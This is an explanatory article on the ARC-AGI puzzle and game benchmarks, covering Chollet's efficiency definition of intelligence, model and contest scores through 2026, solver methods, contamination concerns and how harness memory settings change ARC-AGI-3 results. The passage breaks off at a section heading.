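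François Chollet published the first puzzles alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying knowledge or training data. Cupiał and colleagues supplied knowledge in the form of ready-made skills for NetHack, and DeepMind trained its chess network on enormous amounts of data. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, unlimited prior knowledge or training data hides how well a system can generalise on its own.

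Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, which he calls the scope. He measures that efficiency relative to the system's priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts to learn a task, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far test situations differ from those in practice. It is zero if a method that worked in practice also works unchanged in the test.

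The full formula measures these quantities by the length of computer programs and averages over different courses of training. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, counted as 1, on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first started with priors of 0.1 and needed 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second started with priors of 0.4 and needed 0.8 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.5. On this measure, the first is three times as intelligent as the second, even though they perform equally well.

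Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and outsiders don't know what is in the training data. The puzzles are meant to avoid the need for this calculation by keeping priors and experience roughly equal across solvers. They rely only on knowledge everyone has, and every solver sees the same few examples. A high score is then a sign of efficient learning, provided the solver has not practised on similar puzzles elsewhere.

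*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to this kind of efficiency. But it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, which is enough to justify the test.

### A puzzle from examples to answer

People see the puzzles as coloured squares, while language models usually receive them as numbers from 0 to 9. Each puzzle has at least two example pairs, typically three, and one or more test grids. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30. In this small invented puzzle, 0 is an empty square and the other numbers are colours:

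```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test

1 1 0 0      1 1 0 0       1 0 0 2      0 0 0 2       3 0 0 0
1 0 0 2  ->  1 0 0 0       1 0 0 2  ->  0 0 0 2       3 0 4 4  ->  ?
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 2      0 0 0 2       0 0 4 4
```

In example 1, a single 2 disappears. The rule might be to delete the colour 2, the shape on the right, any single square, or the smaller shape. In example 2, the 2s on the right stay and a pair of 1s disappears, so of these rules only deleting the smaller shape still works. The test grid has a shape of two squares and a shape of four, which gives this answer:

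```
0 0 0 0
0 0 4 4
0 0 4 4
```

A few stranger rules also fit both examples, such as keeping only shapes of exactly three squares. Few people would consider that rule, and it would leave the test grid empty. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the solver may submit two answers for each test grid, and one must be right in every square.

To find the rule, the solver has to see touching squares of the same colour as one object and compare the sizes of two objects. Chollet calls such basic concepts core knowledge, following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's research on children. Core knowledge also includes simple arithmetic and topology, such as whether a shape encloses a space. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues say in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that children typically acquire core knowledge before the age of four and that all humans share it. The public training puzzles use every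 core concept that the hidden ones require.

Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, so a model that has read millions of books has no obvious advantage. It may even be at a disadvantage, because it has to find the shapes in rows of text, as it does with the lines in noughts and crosses.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

By the end of 2024, ARC-AGI-1 no longer separated strong solvers from weak ones well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that programs had solved up to half of it years earlier by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Many contest entries that used little compute could together solve 81% of the private set.

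ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles are more complex and their rules are less like any in the practice examples. ARC Prize uses one set of 120 semi-private puzzles to test commercial models and another set of 120 private puzzles for its offline contest.

ARC Prize also tested ARC-AGI-2 on more people than ARC-AGI-1. Only two people had tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved. The human score of 100% is therefore the group's combined score, not a typical person's. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 64% on its public evaluation puzzles.

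### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the offline contest | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
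| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 98.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, winner of the offline contest | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

OpenAI's o3 made the first big jump in scores. Its higher score took about 172 times as much computing as its lower one, and cost roughly $4,560 per puzzle instead of $26. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

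ARC Prize estimated in 2024 that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). Less than a year later, the best models had solved nearly the whole set.

Ten of the entries in ARC Prize's *Results*, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%. If the semi-private set still has the 100 puzzles it had in 2024, these models miss the equivalent of one and a half puzzles, perhaps the same ones. ARC-AGI-2 still separates weaker models. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 84.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

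The offline contest has stricter conditions. Each program runs on limited hardware without internet access, and competitors must publish their code to win a prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in the results announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won, competing under the name Fields Model. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen's 91.25% score came from hidden puzzles and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

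### Recombining what a model knows

ARC Prize's report on o3 describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs. A prompt calls up a fitting program, and the model runs it. This works well for familiar tasks, but a new puzzle requires a new combination of programs. In the small puzzle above, a model might have programs for finding shapes, counting squares and deleting things, but still fail to combine them into one that deletes the shape with fewer squares. On this view, GPT-4 had more than enough knowledge but could not recombine it.

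Models like o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had not revealed how o3 worked, but ARC Prize guessed that it searched through many such chains, each of which works like a program in ordinary language, and used another model to judge them. Later models clearly check and revise their ideas as they write. The amount they write varies enormously. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

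Test-time training changes the model's weights instead. For each new puzzle, the software briefly trains the model on that puzzle's examples before it answers. With only two or three examples to train on, teams make more by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. Rotations and reflections alone can turn each example into eight. The training gives the model a short period of practice, which the models playing NetHack or Pokémon with fixed weights did not have. The winning entries of both 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training.

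NVARC, the 2025 winner, also trained on large numbers of synthetic puzzles generated by software. According to NVIDIA, where its builders worked, they started from a fairly small language model with about four billion weights. The system cost only 20 cents per puzzle to run, but that excludes the earlier training, which Chollet's formula would count as experience. Generating thousands of similar puzzles to train on is a good example of what he means by buying skill.

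### Writing a rule, testing it and repairing it

In another successful method, which Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop, a language model writes a rule, usually as a program, and keeps repairing it until it fits the examples. Gemini did much the same with the game programs in Lehrach and colleagues' study.

For the small puzzle, the model might first write a program that deletes every 2. That program passes example 1 but fails example 2, where it deletes the column of 2s and leaves the 1s. The model might then write one that deletes the smaller shape, which passes both.

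Jeremy Berman's system wrote its candidate rules in ordinary language, while Eric Pang's wrote them in Python and saved useful code in a library to reuse on later puzzles. SOAR trained a language model on its own earlier attempts and reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

The startup Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), a version with GPT-5.2 later reached 75% for under $8 per puzzle, but on public puzzles, which the model could have seen in training.

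The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributes the high scores on both sets mostly to such software, but says the models also improved a great deal. The model still has to propose the right rule before the software can confirm it. Chollet and colleagues expected companies to build similar loops into their own services, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-6.2's score comes from the model alone.

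### Solvers that have read nothing

Some solvers have never learned from ordinary text, so they show how far a system can get without the knowledge in books and websites.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 76,000 weights | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million weights | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's small transformer | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot, no neural network | – | 13.33% |
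| A model from the 2026 contest, 76 million weights | – | 35.69% |

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on one gaming graphics card. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the examples. For the small puzzle, "Delete the smaller shape" is shorter than a list of the squares to erase in each grid, and it also gives an answer for the test grid.

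Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles, without the test answers. Training took an hour and a half, and the whole run on the public set cost 67 cents.

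In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a system that searches for short programs, guided by hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It has no neural network to train and needs about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, well above either system's own score, so the two apparently solve partly different puzzles.

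These results show that a solver can make fair progress without any written knowledge, but not without priors. Case and Danger wrote core knowledge into their program. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC to treat a puzzle the same way when its colours are swapped or its grids are turned around, whereas a language model has to learn that from data. On ARC-AGI-2, all of these solvers score far below the leading language models. The highest score among these solvers, which Faisal reports, is about 60 percentage points below GPT-6.2's.

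### Do hidden puzzles stay unseen?

ARC Prize acknowledges some risk that the semi-private puzzles have leaked, but such a leak cannot explain Yi-Chia Chen's score of 91.25% on the private ones. However, training on thousands of similar puzzles can prepare a model even for puzzles that have stayed secret.

Chollet and colleagues found a sign of such training while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning about one puzzle, the model wrote: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize had sent it only grids of numbers and had not mentioned ARC-AGI or any colours. ARC-AGI puzzles shown on a screen use green for 3 and magenta for 6. This pairing is arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly learned it from ARC-AGI material and recognised the format.

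The model could have learned the colours from the public puzzles, which use the same ones, or from the many programs and articles about them, so this doesn't show that it had seen any hidden puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe that this familiarity helps models, but they could not say by how much, or whether companies had trained on the puzzles deliberately.

Comparing scores on public and hidden puzzles can reveal memorised answers. In 2024, o3 scored 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones with the smaller amount of computing. With the larger amount, it scored 91.5% and 87.5%. The gaps are modest, and the public puzzles may have been easier. But this comparison cannot detect the benefit of knowing the format, because that would raise both scores. In Chollet's formula, practice on similar puzzles adds to experience and reduces generalisation difficulty,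 so the same score is weaker evidence of intelligence even if every test puzzle is new.

### Is reasoning limited by knowledge?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued more broadly that AI reasoning works reliably on a task when the training data covers enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provides feedback that a program can check. They wrote that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. This goes further than ARC Prize's view in 2024, which was that models lacked the ability to recombine what they knew. By 2026 models could do this, but apparently only in areas they knew well.

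The scores since then are compatible with this claim. Companies could train on the public puzzles and generate more, and the examples in each puzzle provide feedback. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games in a format only a few months old. But the games also require exploration and memory, so the drop may have had little to do with familiarity. GPT-6 then scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, though the test conditions had changed.

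General improvements in reasoning could have produced the same rise on ARC-AGI-2. The claim is also hard to refute, because after any success someone can say that the training data covered the task. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Mathematics meets both conditions, because it has a vast literature and proofs that a computer can check. But the claim rules out very little if a model's knowledge "covers" a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859.

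A fairer test would keep the hidden rules and change the format. Testers could replace the numbers with unfamiliar symbols or the squares with hexagons, then give both versions to models and to people. If the models did much worse on the new version but people did not, the models were probably relying on their familiarity with ARC-AGI. Testers could also train two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-AGI puzzles and one without, and compare their scores on the hidden set.

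## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver studies a few finished examples and fills in a grid. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no examples, only a screen of coloured squares and a few controls. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans scored 100% and the most advanced AI models scored 0.26% when it was released on 25 March 2026. In November, ARC Prize listed a model at 100%, though under different test conditions.

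### How ARC Prize designed the games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the 135 games that ARC Prize set up its own studio to make. Of these, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games are mainly a demonstration. They are easier than the hidden ones and mostly work differently, so practising on them should help less than it did in ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

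The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help, unlike in Super Mario Bros. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

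In a 2025 preview, ARC Prize found that programs could beat some of the games by random search. The winner of the preview competition, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen and tried those. For the full version, ARC Prize tested each game with up to a million random moves and required that these never finish any level after the first. Random play can still finish a first level, with a 1 in 355 chance in the public game ls20.

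The designers also tried to remove anything a player could have learned from books or other games. The screens contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects such as keys or flowers, and they don't rely on conventions such as green for "go". Players need only core knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The games' names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name might give players a clue.

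To check that two games were different enough, ARC Prize considered whether one program could solve both. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

### Meeting cd82 for the first time

One public game, cd82, has six levels. The screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small pattern, but nobody tells the player what these are. A model's instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They also explain how to send a move and keep notes, and the model can see which actions are available.

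A new player has to start by trying the controls. Action 3 rotates the container, and action 5 applies paint. After a few tries, the player may realise that the container's position determines where the paint goes. The player may then notice that the painted area is starting to look like the pattern in the corner, and guess that the goal is to copy it. The player can confirm this guess only by completing the copy and seeing the next level appear.

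The player can now plan to turn the container to the right position, apply the paint and repeat until the two pictures match. By this point, they have built a world model of the game and worked out its goal without a rulebook.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels. Two could not get past level 2, but most of those who got past it finished the game. Apparently, people found it hardest to work out what to do, and could manage the later levels once they had.

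### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC Prize scores action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. This is a practical stand-in for Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, and for each completed level

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%.

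A player who needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for that level, and one who needs three times as many gets 11%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times the human median on a level. (The formula printed in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

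Later levels count for more. The weight of each level is its number, so in a game with six levels the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. Suppose a model finishes four of the six:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 0.36 |
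| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The game score is 4.26 ÷ 21, or about 20%. A second limit stops players from making up for unfinished levels by being fast on the others. A player who finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10 ÷ 21, or 48%, however few moves they use. The final score is the average of the game scores.

ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level. The formula is slightly more lenient. In a game with six levels, a player who gets 115% on the first five can take about a quarter more moves than the baseline on the last and still score 100% overall.

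Only moves in the game count. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without lowering its score.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without telling them that the study had anything to do with AI. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They had one attempt at each game, with no instructions. They were paid $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

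About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% human score therefore applies to the group as a whole, not to a typical tester.

ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts by people, who finished the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to make its model's low score look better, but the estimate is plausible given how many attempts failed.

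The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed it. ARC Prize ranks the people who finished by their number of moves and uses the middle count, or the higher of the middle two. If four people finished, the baseline is the third-lowest count. At launch, it was the second-lowest. ARC Prize changed this in April because a single lucky choice could have too much influence, and also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

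The forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to produce a striking result. The criticism is partly fair, because the human figure measures what a group could solve and the AI figure measures how efficiently one player solved it. But even on the same measure, if the average person scored 48%, models below 1% were still playing very badly.

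momom2 also objects that the scoring cannot measure play that is much better than a human's. This mattered little in March, but became a real limitation once models reached the top of the scale.

### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their runs on the public games. ARC Prize wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the normal test, so ARC Prize encouraged the model to explain itself in separate runs and studied those instead.

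The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move that action 3 rotated the container, and by its sixth that action 5 applied paint. It never combined the two into a plan to copy the pattern, and scored zero.

This resembles the knowing-doing gap, but Opus never stated the right plan, so it also lacked part of the knowledge. GPT-5.5's play in another game, ka59, was closer to a true gap. It correctly described two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but failed to act on this description.

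The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. In cd82, it referred to falling sand and to Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour. Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong came up in other runs. A slight visual resemblance could suggest a whole set of rules, and the model then used its moves to test rules the game did not have.

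Gemini made a similar mistake in Pokémon Blue when it looked for tea that exists only in the remakes. But Gemini had remembered a real fact about a closely related game, while GPT-5.5 borrowed from games unrelated to the one it was playing. Many of the human testers had presumably played Tetris or Pong too, so knowing these games does not by itself stop a player from learning a new one. The models had trouble giving up the comparison when it stopped fitting.

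Finally, a model could finish a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves, believing that a click teleported its character. This mistaken theory was good enough for that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but Opus kept to a version of its theory, clicking on each target to fill it, and got no further.

The game has seven levels, so the first counts for only 1/28 of the total score, or 3.6%. Opus scored 2.04% on that run, which implies a human baseline of about 28 moves, since (28 ÷ 37)² ÷ 28 ≈ 2.04%.

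Opus tended to fail by quickly settling on a theory, often a wrong one, and acting on it confidently. GPT-5.5 tended to come up with more ideas, including correct ones, but fail to commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus recognised the mirror almost at once and finished the first level. In the second, it took more than 200 moves to discover that the mirror's axis could move, and then started to imagine rules about punching holes.

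ARC Prize does not report how often each kind of mistake occurred. Some of the mistakes may come from poor memory rather than poor reasoning because, as OpenAI later pointed out, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. A model without access to its earlier reasoning may well keep returning to ideas it has already rejected.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly over the rest of the year. In September, ARC Prize began reporting results under a second test condition, the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Under the earlier condition, the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize does not label the scores in its list of results by harness, but the July scores predate the Provider Adapter.

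| Date (2026) | System | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
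| December | Tufa Labs | Offline contest, private games | 72.56% |

The jump from 30% in July to nearly 100% in September therefore came partly from better models and partly from a change in the test. Under the Standard harness alone, the best score still rose from 0.5% to 81% in about eight months. Astra's 62.7% was already above OpenAI's estimate for the average person, although that estimate is for the public games. The hidden games are harder, so the average person would probably score lower on them.

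Some models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Finding a rule in a few examples evidently isn't enough to play these games well. A player also has to decide which experiments to run and remember the results.

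### Astra's shorthand

ARC Prize also examined the notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while it played. These were unusually precise compared with other models' notes. For each game, Astra invented a compact, algebra-like notation to record where things were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next.

In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, one plan read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the plan lists three changes in the order Astra had to make them. Another note, `rotate=(49,18)`, recorded where to click to rotate something. In wa30, where the player moves around and carries things, Astra wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, where `P` is the player's position and `empty` means it was carrying nothing.

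These notes contain the kind of information that earlier models lost. Opus 4.7 identified what two actions did in cd82 but not how they worked together, while Astra's plans put actions in order. The notes also resemble the game programs that Gemini wrote for DeepMind, but Astra had no rulebook to translate and, in the Standard harness, could not run what it wrote.

The notation may not have caused the good play. A model that understands a game well can write clear notes about it, and ARC Prize did not test how well Astra would play if it had to write in ordinary sentences.

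### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level.

The strongest models tend either to miss the idea of a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had thought that models might learn to finish the games but would still need much more exploration than people. For these models and these games, turning knowledge into action no longer seems to be the main difficulty. Gemma2 27B had that difficulty in the bandit task, where it often calculated the right button and then pressed another.

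The comparison favours Astra in some ways. People had no scratch pad, and ARC Prize asked them to finish after about 20 minutes on a game. They earned a bonus for solving games rather than for using few moves, so they had little reason to stop and think before pressing a key. Some did restart a level to finish it more efficiently, but others may have explored freely because extra moves carried no penalty. According to OpenAI, the models were not told how ARC Prize would score them either, but they reason at length before each move.

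Astra learned from less experience than people did, but it cost far more. Its best run cost about $18,800 for the 55 semi-private games, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### The offline contest

The offline contest uses the private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. Nobody received the $700,000 grand prize, which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, requires a score of 100%.

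Tufa Labs had also won an interim prize in June, with an entry called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, The Duck used Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, which treated each game as a programming problem. The software turned the grid into Python variables, and the model wrote and ran short programs to examine it before choosing a move. The model could also view the screen as an image or zoom in on part of it. When the history grew too long, the software deleted the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that the model did worse with ready-made tools than when it improvised.

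This result is strong evidence that a system can learn games it has never seen, because no company could have trained on the private games. But Tufa Labs built its system for ARC-AGI-3, so its score is weaker evidence of how well the same model would learn other kinds of games. Astra is a general model, and ARC Prize's harnesses contain no strategies for these games.

### How far the results reach

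The semi-private games are about as close to unseen as a test of commercial models can get. They have no walkthroughs, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public games. Earlier models knew a great deal about video games but scored under 1%, so general knowledge of games was not enough, and Astra must have learned most of what it needed by playing.

By September, however, the format had been public for months, along with 25 complete games and recordings of hundreds of people playing them. As with the earlier puzzles, a company could train a model on large numbers of similar games, a risk that *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges. The model would then have learned that the first level is a lesson, that every level has a solution, and that a pattern in the corner may be a target. The human testers had no such preparation. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not say whether OpenAI trained it on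 similar games.

ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by making the hidden games different from the public ones, but all of them share the same grid and controls. The best check would again be to change the format. If Astra still learned games in the new format in fewer moves than people, practice on ARC-AGI-3 would be a very unlikely explanation.

The games are also short. Most people who finish one take less than ten minutes, whereas a game of NetHack or a campaign of Earthborne Rangers takes many hours. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so the player can learn what a control does by trying it once. In Slay the Spire, the player has to judge a card from a few fights whose outcomes depend partly on luck. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 also has a fixed goal that the player knows can be reached.

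ARC Prize points out these limits and says Astra's result does not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released the games, it said that even a perfect score would not be proof. It does consider Astra a major advance, and says Astra did what ARC-AGI-3 requires, which is to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves and reach a goal in it without instructions.

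### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It focuses on what the organisers call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Case and Danger similarly describe it as a test of open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself, then uses its new abilities to improve itself further.

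Invention will be harder to score than play. In ARC-AGI-3, the software can detect when a player has finished a level and count the moves. To score an invention, a tester has to decide whether the idea is useful and whether the model could have learned it from its training data.

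## How memory and tools change the score on the same game

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3. The main difference was the harness. The player has to learn each game during play, so a harness that discards part of what a model has learned can make the model look much less able than it is.

OpenAI demonstrated the effect in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning between moves and used compaction, which summarises old history instead of deleting it. Sol also wrote about a sixth as much text, and it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

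### What Sol lost between moves

Sol writes private reasoning before it replies or makes a move. OpenAI trains its models with this reasoning left in the conversation, and ChatGPT also keeps it there. But ARC Prize's harness discarded the reasoning after every move.

Suppose Sol is playing cd82, the game about copying a pattern with paint. On move 10, it reasons that action 3 turns the container, that action 5 applies the paint, and that the pattern in the corner may be the target. It chooses action 3 and adds a short note, such as "turn container". Before move 11, the harness deletes the reasoning. Sol can still see its earlier moves and the note, but not its guess about the target, so it has to interpret the game again and may reach a different conclusion.

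Later Sol also lost its oldest moves, because the harness deleted the oldest messages when the history grew past 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the history could hold only about 42 screens. If Sol tested a control early in a long game, it might have no record of the result later. Once deletion began, the history also stayed nearly full, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

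Sol spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was kept. In longer games, compaction helped it retain what it had learned. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so it is unclear which helped more.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring also magnifies the effect of forgetting. Because the formula squares action efficiency, a model whose better memory halves its moves can quadruple its score for a level. The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% therefore doesn't mean that Sol understood three times as many games.

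Lost reasoning can also look like a knowing-doing gap. Suppose a model states the right rule at move 10, the harness then deletes it, and the model makes a move at move 60 that doesn't follow it. A tester who reads the complete record might think the model still had the rule and failed to apply it. To measure the gap properly, a tester has to check what was still in the model's context when it chose the move.

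### The argument over fair settings

ARC Prize had deliberately chosen the same simple harness for every model. As The Decoder summarised its reasoning in July, official scores should count only the model's own performance, because a future artificial general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with new tasks.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, responding to OpenAI, rejected harnesses that developers build to solve the test or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. Chollet admitted that companies would then use different settings, which could make comparisons less equal, but he considered this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

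People also disputed whether the common harness treated companies equally. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize may have used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features available for Claude. If so, identical rules would have lowered Sol's score more than Claude's.

OpenAI also compared Sol and Claude on different sets of games. Sol's 38.3% was on the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in the paper that introduced them, but as harder in its testing policy. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better.

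In September, ARC Prize decided to report two scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness score compares models through the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model plays with the memory features its own company designed.

### Two scores for each model

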